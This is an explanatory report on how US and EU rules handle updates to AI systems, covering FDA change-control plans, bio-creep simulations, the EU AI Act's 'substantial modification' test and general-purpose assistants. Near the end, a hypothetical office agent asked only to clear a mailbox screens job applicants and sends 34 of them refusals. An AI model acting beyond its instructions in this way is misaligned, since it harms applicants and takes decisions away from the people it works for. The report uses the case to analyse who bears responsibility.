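A plan can authorise a long series of updates, and even if each one looks harmless, the last version may be much worse than the first. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and the company may release an update if sensitivity drops by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. The first update can take sensitivity to 89 per cent, the second to 88 and the tenth to 80. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the tool would then miss 200 instead of 100, although every update followed the rule. If the limit were measured from the original version instead, sensitivity could not fall below 89 per cent, and the tool would miss at most 110 patients.

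The Fibresolve test included 83 patients with the disease, so a single patient moved sensitivity by 1.2 points. A test of that size cannot reliably detect a one-point loss, which is one reason companies choose wider margins. But a wide margin makes it riskier to compare each version only with the one before it. The first version of Fibresolve identified 41 per cent of patients with the disease, so a margin of 10 points sets the limit for the second at 31 per cent. If the company compared a third version only with the second, the limit could drop to 21 per cent. The Fibresolve protocol guards against this by also requiring sensitivity to stay above 30 per cent.

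Repeated testing creates another problem, which a fixed baseline does not solve. A test with a 5 per cent error rate will wrongly pass, on average, one useless change in 20. If a company tests 20 useless changes and the results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. This can happen to an honest company simply because it tests many changes.

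The company could reduce this risk by making each test stricter. With an error rate of 0.25 per cent per test, the chance that at least one of the 20 useless changes passes falls to about 5 per cent. However, a stricter test also rejects more real improvements unless the company collects more data. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given improvement with a one-sided test, it would need a little over twice as many patients.

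The FDA's guidance only partly deals with repeated testing. The agency asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. But it lets a company repeat a failed test if the company finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is sensible when, say, someone loaded the wrong files, though it could also give a company several chances to pass.

### A simulation of approval rules

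If drug trials only have to show that each new drug is about as good as the last approved one, the approved drugs can get slowly worse. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether the same could happen under the FDA's proposal for software. They thought the risk might be greater because companies can change software far more quickly and easily than develop a drug. They also noted that the FDA had not said how a company's approval procedure should work.

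In Feng and colleagues' model, a company proposes a new version at regular intervals, for example every month. An automatic rule determines whether to release it by comparing it with earlier versions on data from recent patients. The company may propose any change, including a harmful one, but the intended use stays the same. The researchers judge each version only by its accuracy, which in the simulations means sensitivity and specificity.

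They needed a definition of an acceptable update. Let m₁(f) and m₂(f) be the sensitivity and specificity of version f, and let ε be the margin. An update from f to g is acceptable if:

- mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − ε on both measures, so that neither gets worse by more than the margin; and
- mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) on at least one measure, so that something improves.

In the simulations, the margin was 5 percentage points. Under this definition, a series of acceptable updates can still make the software worse. Suppose the first version scores 80 per cent on both sensitivity and specificity. The second loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, so it scores 77.5 and 81.25, which is acceptable. The third gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity, so it scores 78.75 on both. It is acceptable compared with the second version but worse than the first on both measures.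 A company could repeat this pair of updates indefinitely.

Feng and colleagues compared six approval rules. At the two extremes, the company either never updates the software or releases every new version without a test. Another two rules used ordinary tests with a 5 per cent error rate, one comparing each new version with the latest approved version and the other comparing it with the original.

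The remaining two rules compare each proposal with every version approved so far and limit the errors over a series of tests. Both start with the oldest version and stop at the first comparison that the proposal fails. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The simpler rule keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a set limit. Feng and colleagues chose a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 time steps. Each round of tests uses up some of the permitted error, and the company gets it back once that round has left the window.

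The other rule also lets the company earn a larger budget when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, which is the last version to have shown such an improvement. Feng and colleagues did not reward every approval, because a company could then alternate between two versions, each an acceptable replacement for the other, and collect a reward each time.

They ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, the company's proposals followed the alternating pattern above and slowly got worse. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. In the third, the company retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data. The table gives sensitivity in per cent. The first two columns of figures show the sensitivity of the last approved version, and the third shows the average over the whole period.

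| Approval rule | Slow decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Growing data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Release everything | – | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Compare with all versions, error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| Compare with all versions, budget that grows with progress | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

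The rule based only on the latest version did worst in the slow decline, where it approved about nine updates and lost around seven points on both measures. Feng and colleagues left out the rule that releases everything, since it would obviously have done even worse. But the latest-version rule did slightly better than any other when the proposals rose and fell. It correctly rejected updates during the falling stretches because both measures got worse at every step, and it failed only when each loss came with a small gain elsewhere.

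Comparing updates with the original software had the opposite weakness. It prevented most of the slow decline, but when the proposals improved and then worsened, it approved about 42 updates, including ones that made the software worse. By then the software was so much better than the original that even a large decline left it above that standard. Sensitivity ended at about 75 per cent, compared with about 80 under the error-budget rules.

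The error-budget rules did well in both of these simulations but were slow to approve good updates. With growing data, every rule that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95 or 96 per cent. But average sensitivity over the whole period, while patients were using the software, was nearly ten percentage points lower with an error budget than when the company released every proposed update. The budgeted rules also lagged in a fourth simulation, in which every proposal was a large improvement.

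In the last simulation, Feng and colleagues made the accuracy of the versions rise and fall in cycles. In the hardest case the cycles were out of step, and each proposed version was worse on average than the one in use but looked better at certain moments. The simpler error-budget rule then approved bad updates, and sensitivity ended at 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for software that never changed. The rule's guarantee depends on the ranking of versions staying roughly the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) is about finding rules that still control errors when the data shift.

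These results show that bio-creep can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Feng and colleagues designed the slow decline to get past the rule, and few companies would deliberately propose a series of worse products. A company could do so by accident, though, if it simplified its software to save money or repeatedly fitted the model too closely to its training data. Feng and colleagues also assume that the company soon learns which patients really had the disease. They acknowledge that this can be difficult, because a test result affects what doctors do next. For example, if nobody reads the mammograms that the software labels normal, the company won't quickly learn which cancers the software missed.

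### Baselines, budgets and full reviews

In its 2024 guidance, the FDA avoids the weakest of these rules. It asks companies to test each new version against both the original and the last modified version. In an appendix, it also asks how they will compare new versions with "previously validated versions", which comes close to comparing with all earlier versions. But the FDA lets each company propose the margins and statistical tests for its own plan, and it sets no limit on errors over the whole series of updates.

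A later version of a device can replace the original as the baseline. Under section 515C, another company that claims its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes, which keeps unreviewed updates out of the chain of predicates. However, once the FDA clears an updated version in a later 510(k), that version can serve as a predicate. The device's maker has to summarise the changes made under the plan, and the FDA wants to understand how the device now performs, but it does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate. Small losses in performance could therefore become part of the new baseline unless reviewers notice them in the current figures.

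A fixed baseline can also become too low for the way people use the product. Suppose the mammogram software improves from 90 to 96 per cent sensitivity, and radiologists start to read unflagged scans more quickly. A later update brings sensitivity down to 89 per cent. That is still acceptable if the margin is one point below the original, but the original figure dates from when radiologists read those scans carefully. The comparison with the last modified version should catch a sudden drop like this, but it could miss the same loss spread over several updates.

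Error budgets deal with the number of tests more directly, but they need data that companies may not have. The patients in the Fibresolve study came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018, and only 83 of them had the disease. Doubling that number to allow a stricter test could take years. Feng and colleagues also found that a company that never replenishes its error budget eventually uses it up and can't approve any more changes, however good. If the company replenishes the budget after a fixed period, the guarantee covers only that period. With the researchers' settings and monthly proposals, the limit would allow about one and a half bad approvals over ten years.

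For this reason, Feng and colleagues suggest that a company could release updates quickly under an automatic rule, with experts carrying out a comprehensive review every couple of years. EU lawmakers have also received a proposal for periodic reassessment, and some AI developers have adopted six-month cycles for evaluating their own models. Regular reviews limit how long a decline can go unnoticed, and they take place whether or not anyone judges a particular update to be significant.

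A full review every two years would also take a lot of work. If all of the roughly 1,600 AI devices that the FDA has authorised had plans, the agency would have to do about 800 reviews a year, five times the 159 AI devices it cleared through 510(k)s in 2024. The real number would be lower, because many devices have no plan and some companies rarely change their software. The FDA could also review only devices that had changed several times or were especially risky. But even a smaller programme would take reviewers away from new products, and companies might delay improvements until after the next review.

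The best argument for a full review is that reviewers could look at more than accuracy. The rules that Feng and colleagues tested are meant to stop software from getting worse, so they would allow a long run of real improvements. Those improvements could lead radiologists to stop checking the scans that the mammogram software does not flag, even if every update followed the plan. To find that out, someone would have to visit the hospital and watch how people used the software.

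## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The FDA's change rules cover medical devices, while the EU AI Act applies a single test to AI in many fields, including recruitment, education and medicine. Anyone who alters a high-risk AI system must work out whether the change is a "substantial modification". If it is, the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

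Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as it does for many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. A provider may decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm and classify it as not high-risk. CERRE points out that the rule on substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems, so it no longer covers that system unless a national market surveillance authority disagrees with the classification.

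### The parts of the definition

The definition is in Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It alters an AI system that is already on the EU market or in service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
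- It either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed".

Companies often try a new version on some of their live users before releasing it to everyone, which makes it hard to determine when a modification occurs. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a vendor sends one job applicant in twenty to an updated version of its software, this could count as research on an unreleased product or as deployment of a modified one, as CERRE notes. If it counts as deployment, the vendor might need a new assessment before running the test. Article 60 permits such tests but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

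The word "affects" in the EU definition is also ambiguous, because the definition does not specify how large the effect must be or whether it has to be harmful. The US test is whether a change could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness. A retrained mammogram reader that finds more cancers still meets the Act's accuracy requirement, so its maker could argue that compliance is unaffected. CERRE seems to read the word more broadly. It suggests that guidance should cover changes in output that significantly affect performance against functional requirements, which would include large gains as well as losses.

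If the mammogram software began to read scans alone, its maker would have a much weaker case that the modification was not substantial. The assessed purpose would have changed, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. CERRE lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that may affect compliance, alongside changes to the model, the surrounding system and the safeguards. A hospital that reorganised its reading room might therefore raise the question without changing the software, though it is debatable whether that would be "a change to an AI system".

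Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives the same exemption. It is the Act's counterpart to the American PCCP. A recruitment tool could thus keep adjusting its rankings in response to managers' feedback. But CERRE stresses that the system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create unexamined risks.

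### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A separate rule covers anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The new provider takes on the original provider's legal duties, including the conformity assessment, even if it is a retailer or a hospital with no experience of making software.

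The original provider must supply information, reasonable technical access and other help. CERRE finds that the Act does not specify which documents this covers or how the duty fits with trade secret protection. The modifier also appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider what it has done. The original provider may therefore first learn of a modification when its customer asks for help with the assessment.

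### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The idea of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. In the 2022 edition of its Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, the European Commission set out when a changed product counts as a new one. All three of these criteria must hold:

- The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
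- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

Like the Blue Guide, Article 3(23) compares a change with what the first assessment foresaw, but it does not require a change of purpose to come with more risk. Suppose a vendor adapts an assessed recruitment tool for a new purpose that is no riskier than the old one. The tool is still the same product under the Blue Guide, but under the AI Act the new purpose is enough to make it a new system, unless the vendor had planned for it. Unlike the Blue Guide, Article 3(23) does not mention performance, so better performance counts under the Act only if it affects compliance or changes the purpose.

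Under the Blue Guide, the company doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. It may also treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. According to CERRE, the EU's new Machinery Regulation makes a similar definition of substantial modification legally binding from January 2027.

### Changes to a recruitment tool

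CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys software to screen job applications. The software has passed a conformity assessment for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would suit the job.

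If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The retailer would become the provider of a system that another company built. It is less clear which of the changes would have been enough alone. Adding video analysis of outside applicants for the same retail jobs would not change the purpose, so the answer would depend on whether it made the system less accurate, less fair or otherwise riskier.

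**More job roles.** In a milder variant, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the software for all its vacancies. The listed use is still recruitment. However, the vendor had the software assessed for entry-level retail roles, and the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context of use, so on a literal reading the purpose has changed. CERRE considers the position ambiguous when a purpose expands within a single listed use, and asks for guidance on how much expansion is too much. The retailer could also argue that it has changed only the jobs it uses the AI system for, not the system itself.

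**Routine retraining.** The HR department might instead retrain the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. The purpose stays the same. If the vendor planned for this retraining and set limits on it, the change is not substantial as long as the results stay within those limits. Without such a plan, it depends on whether the retraining affects the system's compliance with the Act. Retraining can slightly change how well the model performs for different demographic groups, and the Act gives no figure for how large a change would affect compliance.

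**New weights and a lower cut-off.** The retailer can also use the vendor's settings page to change how the software weighs skills and how high a candidate must score to be shortlisted. These changes leave the code and the training data as they were, but their effect on applicants can be large. In a made-up example, 100 men and 100 women apply. With the old cut-off, the software shortlists 30 men and 27 women, so the women's rate is 90 per cent of the men's. With the lower one, it shortlists 50 men and 38 women, and the figure falls to 76 per cent. The vendor built the settings page, so it plainly foresaw that customers would change the settings. The definition does not settle whether that amounts to foreseeing every combination they might choose.

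**A new underlying model.** When the vendor itself replaces the general-purpose model inside the product, it remains the provider. According to CERRE, whether the change is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the upgrade or the exemption for continued learning covers it. That exemption looks like a poor fit, because the old model has not learned anything. The vendor would do better to show that it had planned the swap, although it could only have described the tests a replacement would have to pass, since the new model did not yet exist.

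### A planned update that upsets other systems

Article 3(23) treats each system separately, which causes problems when systems depend on each other. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that has linked four high-risk systems from different vendors. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and decide who can go home.

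The provider of System A releases an update that it had declared in advance. The update recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the providers of Systems B and C validated their products with the old ratings, and the new ratings may fall outside the range they tested.

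Suppose the old version of System A rated a 78-year-old woman as high-risk and the new version, more accurately, rates her as low-risk. System C now waits for a bigger change in her heart rate or blood pressure before it calls a nurse. Its provider chose that looser threshold by studying patients the old version rated as low-risk, and few of them may have been like her. The alarm could come too late even though System A has improved and nobody has changed System C. System D might then free her bed too early.

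The risk to the patient has changed, even if none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that two other duties in the Act are relevant: suppliers must agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system, and providers must monitor their products after release. Both could help if vendors warned each other about updates. But the Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify one another of changes, and the hospital may be the only party that knows which systems it has connected.

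### Cybersecurity and medical devices

The definition closest to Article 3(23) is in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices. Under that law, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the purpose for which the product was assessed. Companies have much more guidance on this test than on Article 3(23). On 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced a non-binding document with 67 examples. Formal adoption was to wait until all the language versions were ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

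Under the guidance, the size of a change is irrelevant. In a March 2026 draft, the European Commission advised manufacturers to consider whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of attacks they already knew about. A "remember me" button is a small feature, but it stores login tokens on the user's device, where someone could steal them. If the manufacturer had not assessed that risk, adding the button is a substantial modification. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) interprets the final text the same way, stating that neither the version number nor the amount of new code determines whether a modification is substantial.

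Better performance alone is not a substantial modification. In one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer replaces a faulty memory module in a server with a better one. The server performs better, but the risk assessment still covers its use, so the replacement is an ordinary repair. The European Commission would call it a substantial modification if the new module changed how the server carried out its core functions in a way the manufacturer had not considered.

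Security patches are generally exempt because they reduce risk, but a patch that gives the product a new purpose is not. For example, a company gives file-encryption software a new purpose if it fixes a flaw by making users upload their files to its own servers. A company also cannot avoid the substantial modification test by shipping a new feature together with a patch, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024).

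Customers who modify a product may also have less to do under the Cyber Resilience Act than under the AI Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, if a change does not affect the security of the whole product, the modifier is responsible only for the modified part, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. Under the AI Act, the retailer in the recruitment example would become the provider of the entire modified system. That seems a heavy burden for adding one feature, though bias in a ranking system is often harder to trace to a single component than a security flaw is.

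For medical devices, the main EU guidance on software changes is MDCG 2020-3, from the Medical Device Coordination Group. It covers devices that still rely on certificates issued before the current Medical Device Regulation, and helps their makers decide whether a change is "significant" under the transitional rules. CERRE describes it as a flowchart with specific examples of significant and non-significant software changes, which makes it closer in form to the FDA's guidance than to Article 3(23). CERRE recommends that the Commission's AI Office write similar lists for the AI Act.

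Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, as Schutzwerk notes. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to leave older products unchanged, even when an upgrade would be useful. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports some relief, since modifying such a product does not oblige anyone to bring all of it up to the new standard.

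### Why a provider might write the first assessment broadly

In two more examples from the Commission's draft, a product that monitors machines later gains control of them, and whether the change is substantial depends heavily on the original documentation. In the first, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that displays data from factory machines but cannot control them. A later version can adjust the machines' settings and restart them after a fault, which the Commission considers a substantial modification. In the second, a manufacturer sells a monitoring system with its automatic controls switched off. Its original risk assessment already covers turning them on later, including safeguards that let an operator take over, so turning them on is not a substantial modification.

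If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, a recruitment vendor would gain by having its software assessed from the start for jobs at all levels, promotions, yearly retraining and a range of cut-offs. Its customers could then make those changes without becoming providers. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who pays for reassessment later. A narrow assessment costs the vendor less at first, but some of its customers will have to do the reassessment themselves.

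A broad assessment should take more work, since the provider has to show that the system complies in every use the assessment covers. Evidence that software ranks shop assistants fairly does little to show that it ranks accountants fairly. A provider could write a broad description and support it with thin evidence. If the provider carries out the assessment itself, an outsider may not notice the gap until something goes wrong. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a PCCP before the company can use it.

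A provider can also assess only so much in advance. The maker of the mammogram software could write at the outset that the product will one day read scans alone, but it could not show that this would be safe until the software was good enough to do it. A broad first assessment that covered such a change would either fail or depend on future tests that someone would still have to carry out and check.

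### Reassessing accumulated updates

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, because companies might otherwise put off improvements for fear of a new assessment. It recognises that many small changes could undermine a lenient rule, the same problem as bio-creep in medical software. As a safeguard, it suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of updates, none substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification.

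For a recruitment tool retrained every month, a yearly comparison with the assessed version would show whether small shifts in how it treats men and women had added up, and would be cheaper than a full assessment after each update. But a company whose product had barely changed would still have to gather evidence to prove it, and CERRE says that regulators should weigh the benefit against this burden. CERRE does not estimate the cost or say how often the comparison should be made.

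Under the proposal, a review in December might find that twelve updates together amount to a substantial modification. The company may then have been selling a new, unassessed system for some months, and lawmakers or the AI Office would have to decide whether it had broken the law. A company that expected a penalty would have little reason to look hard for accumulated change.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a stake in these rules, were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of papers containing the proposal. CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the content. Exempting everyday updates from new assessments would suit the companies, but the periodic review would add to their work, so the paper does not simply reflect industry's wishes.

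### Application dates and missing guidelines

Nobody has yet had to apply Article 3(23) under the high-risk rules, because lawmakers have postponed those rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies needed for conformity assessment. The rules for Annex III systems, such as the recruitment tool, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives both dates.

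The European Commission is legally required to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* sets no deadline for them. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among planned documents. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published them, although in May and June it consulted on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk.

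The delay matters most to companies now preparing their first assessments. They have to describe the changes they foresee without knowing how much detail the Commission will expect, and a change they leave out could later require a new assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act guidance is the best available model for how the Commission might separate routine updates from substantial ones, but it covers only cybersecurity. It offers little help in judging a retrained model that is more accurate overall but less fair to one group of applicants.

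## What counts as the purpose of a general-purpose system

The EU AI Act's test of substantial modification compares a changed system with the one that passed its first conformity assessment, but many AI products have never had such an assessment. A company can sell a chat assistant that drafts letters, writes code and summarises documents without anyone assessing it for those uses. CERRE points out that such general-purpose systems lack the reference point the test relies on. If the next version is much better at comparing job applicants, a regulator has no assessed purpose to compare it with.

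A narrower label doesn't entirely solve the problem. EU medical device law requires providers to define, estimate and reduce their products' risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a language model's general abilities conflict with this approach, even after a company has adapted the model to one medical task. Providers identify risks based on what the product is for, but a model adapted to summarise heart scans will probably still answer a question about antidepressants.

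The European Commission proposes to infer a general-purpose system's purpose from how the provider presents the system. If a customer later gives the system a high-risk purpose, Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act makes the customer responsible.

### The deemed-purpose rule

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) take the first approach. The Commission looks at everything the provider supplies with the system, including contracts, usage policies, advertisements and technical documentation. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do.

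The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. It must do so before release, and a system can be high-risk even if nobody ever uses it in a high-risk way, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't change the classification, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems.

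Capability plays no part in the Act's definition of intended purpose, but the reference to what a system can do makes it relevant. Suppose a company advertises an assistant "for any office task". The first version can read only a page at a time, so nobody could sensibly use it to rank 500 job applications. The second version can rank them in a few minutes. The advertising is the same, but the company now has a much weaker argument that recruitment falls outside the product's purpose. A capability gain can therefore widen the purpose of a broadly marketed system, although the Commission might have considered the first version high-risk too.

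The rule is still provisional. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation closed on 23 June 2026, with a final version to follow. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted it. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

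The best reason for the rule is that without it, a provider could profit from high-risk uses while avoiding the duties attached to them. It could advertise its assistant for every task in a business, sell it to recruiters, and then say it never intended the product for recruitment. The provider is also usually better placed than its customers to carry out those duties. A shop that pays a monthly fee for an assistant cannot inspect the training data or correct a bias in the model.

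Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, wrote that the rule changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. DLA Piper (2026) described it as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warned that providers may struggle to rebut it because many advertise a wide range of uses. Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), takes the draft's more than 130 pages of examples as a sign that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

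The rule also fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of intended purpose. That definition depends on what the provider specifies, but under the draft a system can acquire a purpose because its provider specified nothing. The Act also places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, whereas the Commission would treat foreseeability as a reason to include a use. The Commission could reply that misuse means going against the stated purpose, so no use of a product advertised for everything counts as misuse. That reply is fair when the provider did advertise so broadly, but it is less convincing when the provider simply described a text editor with AI features and never thought about recruitment.

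The rule also faces a practical objection. A provider that excluded none of the areas in Annex III would have to show that its assistant complied with the Act in all of them, and hardly any company could produce that evidence. Most providers will probably write exclusions instead, so the rule may lead to clearer documents but few additional assessments.

### Whether a line in the terms of service should be enough

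The Commission says a provider cannot avoid the rule by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. It wants limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

If a company's terms forbid using its assistant for hiring, but its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the five best candidates, the exclusion should not count. The website promotes the use that the terms forbid, and far more customers will see the website than the terms.

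A company whose terms forbid using the product for hiring, but whose advertisements show only emails and spreadsheets, is harder to judge. The advertisements are consistent with the terms but don't mention the limit. On a strict reading, the company has not described the limit across all its materials. A looser reading seems fairer, because no advertisement can list every forbidden use. The company should at least have to put the limit in the instructions, where the people who set up the product will see it.

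It makes sense to treat an exclusion in the terms as one piece of evidence and check it against the company's conduct. If an exclusion were always enough, every provider would add one, since it takes almost no effort to write, and the rule would have no effect. But ignoring exclusions entirely would mean that a company could not sell a capable general assistant without complying with the high-risk rules, however careful it was. To check the company's conduct, an authority could ask whether salespeople approach recruitment departments, whether the assistant warns a user who uploads a stack of CVs, and what the company does when it learns that a customer is breaking the terms.

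The draft doesn't require providers to block excluded uses technically. A block would be strong evidence of intent, but it would also prevent harmless uses of the same document, such as correcting the spelling in one's own CV.

### A CV filter and an office assistant

Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that are not already high-risk, and expressly includes general-purpose ones. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of such a system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and must carry out a conformity assessment. The rule therefore matters most when the original provider has successfully excluded high-risk uses. Otherwise, the system is high-risk from the start and the original provider is responsible.

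In CERRE's clearest example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, inserts them into a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Although the company has not altered the underlying model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III.

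CERRE contrasts this with a company that licenses the same system as an assistant for all its employees. Human resources (HR) staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Nobody has built a recruiting tool or decided that the company should have one, and CERRE finds it unclear whether Article 25(1)(c) applies.

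The two cases can be very similar in practice. An HR employee could write a prompt that scores each CV against the job description, save it and share it with colleagues. The saved prompt would do much the same job as the CV filter, without anyone writing software. It makes little difference to a rejected applicant whether a developer or a recruiter wrote the prompt.

Suppose a company gives the assistant to 2,000 employees, and three people in HR use it to compare candidates. If occasional use is enough, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess a model it cannot inspect. CERRE warns that a low threshold could put many organisations in this position and would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. With a high threshold, a company could let an unassessed system shape most of its hiring as long as it never made this use official.

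A workable dividing line might be whether the organisation regularly relies on the output when choosing people. The Act's exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk already covers some preparatory tasks. Summarising a university transcript looks like preparation, but comparing candidates systematically is much closer to the decision, especially if the recruiter reads only the comparison.

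CERRE's example of a university raises the same question. Lecturers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand against those answers. They never give the assistant a student's paper, but a mistake in a model answer could make every student in the class lose a mark. CERRE does not say whether this should count as high-risk use. It asks for guidance on systems that gradually move into high-risk use through staff's everyday actions, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detailed examples.

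A provider has a second reason to exclude high-risk uses. Article 25(2) requires it to help a customer who becomes the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the Act leaves open what form this restriction must take and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards. Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to help the makers of high-risk systems, has no such exception, so a provider exempt under Article 25(2) might still have to help under Article 25(4).

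The assessment could then involve nobody who knows the model well enough. The customer has the legal duty but lacks the information, and the original provider may not know that the customer is a recruiter. CERRE considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, for a company that offers its system to many customers through an API to monitor everything they do with it.

### When an agent enters a regulated activity

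In both of CERRE's recruitment cases, a person chose to use AI on a job application. There may be no such choice with an agent, a system that plans a series of steps and carries them out using tools such as email or databases. CERRE describes a provider that adds planning and tool use to a general-purpose system, which a customer has connected to software across its organisation. The system may then take part in high-risk activities that no operator has deployed it for.

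For example, an office manager tells an agent to clear old messages from a shared mailbox. Among them are 40 applications for a vacant post. The agent works out that the vacancy closed last week, forwards six applications that seem to match the advertisement to the head of department, and sends the other 34 applicants a refusal. The manager asked only for the mailbox to be cleared, but the agent has screened job applicants, which is a high-risk use under Annex III.

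CERRE finds that Article 25(1)(c) suits such cases badly because it was written for someone who deliberately gives a system a new purpose. The Commission's draft helps with the related problem of linked AI systems. According to Arthur Cox, it treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and extends this to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a recruiting tool into five harmless-looking agents. This helps an authority decide what to classify, but leaves open who is responsible for it.

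The customer is one candidate, because it connected the agent to the mailbox and could have kept job applications out of the agent's reach. It also knows which of its activities the law regulates. However, a small business may not realize that a request to tidy a mailbox could lead to a hiring decision, and it has little control over how the agent interprets instructions.

The provider knows more about how the agent behaves than the customer does, and can make it stop and ask before it rejects an applicant. The case for holding the provider responsible is strongest when it added the new abilities in an update. A customer that bought a writing assistant in January and finds in June that it can send emails has not modified anything. CERRE notes that either the original provider or a third party can change a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The deemed-purpose rule also supports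 holding the provider responsible, because high-risk uses become easier to foresee once an agent can act on a whole mailbox.

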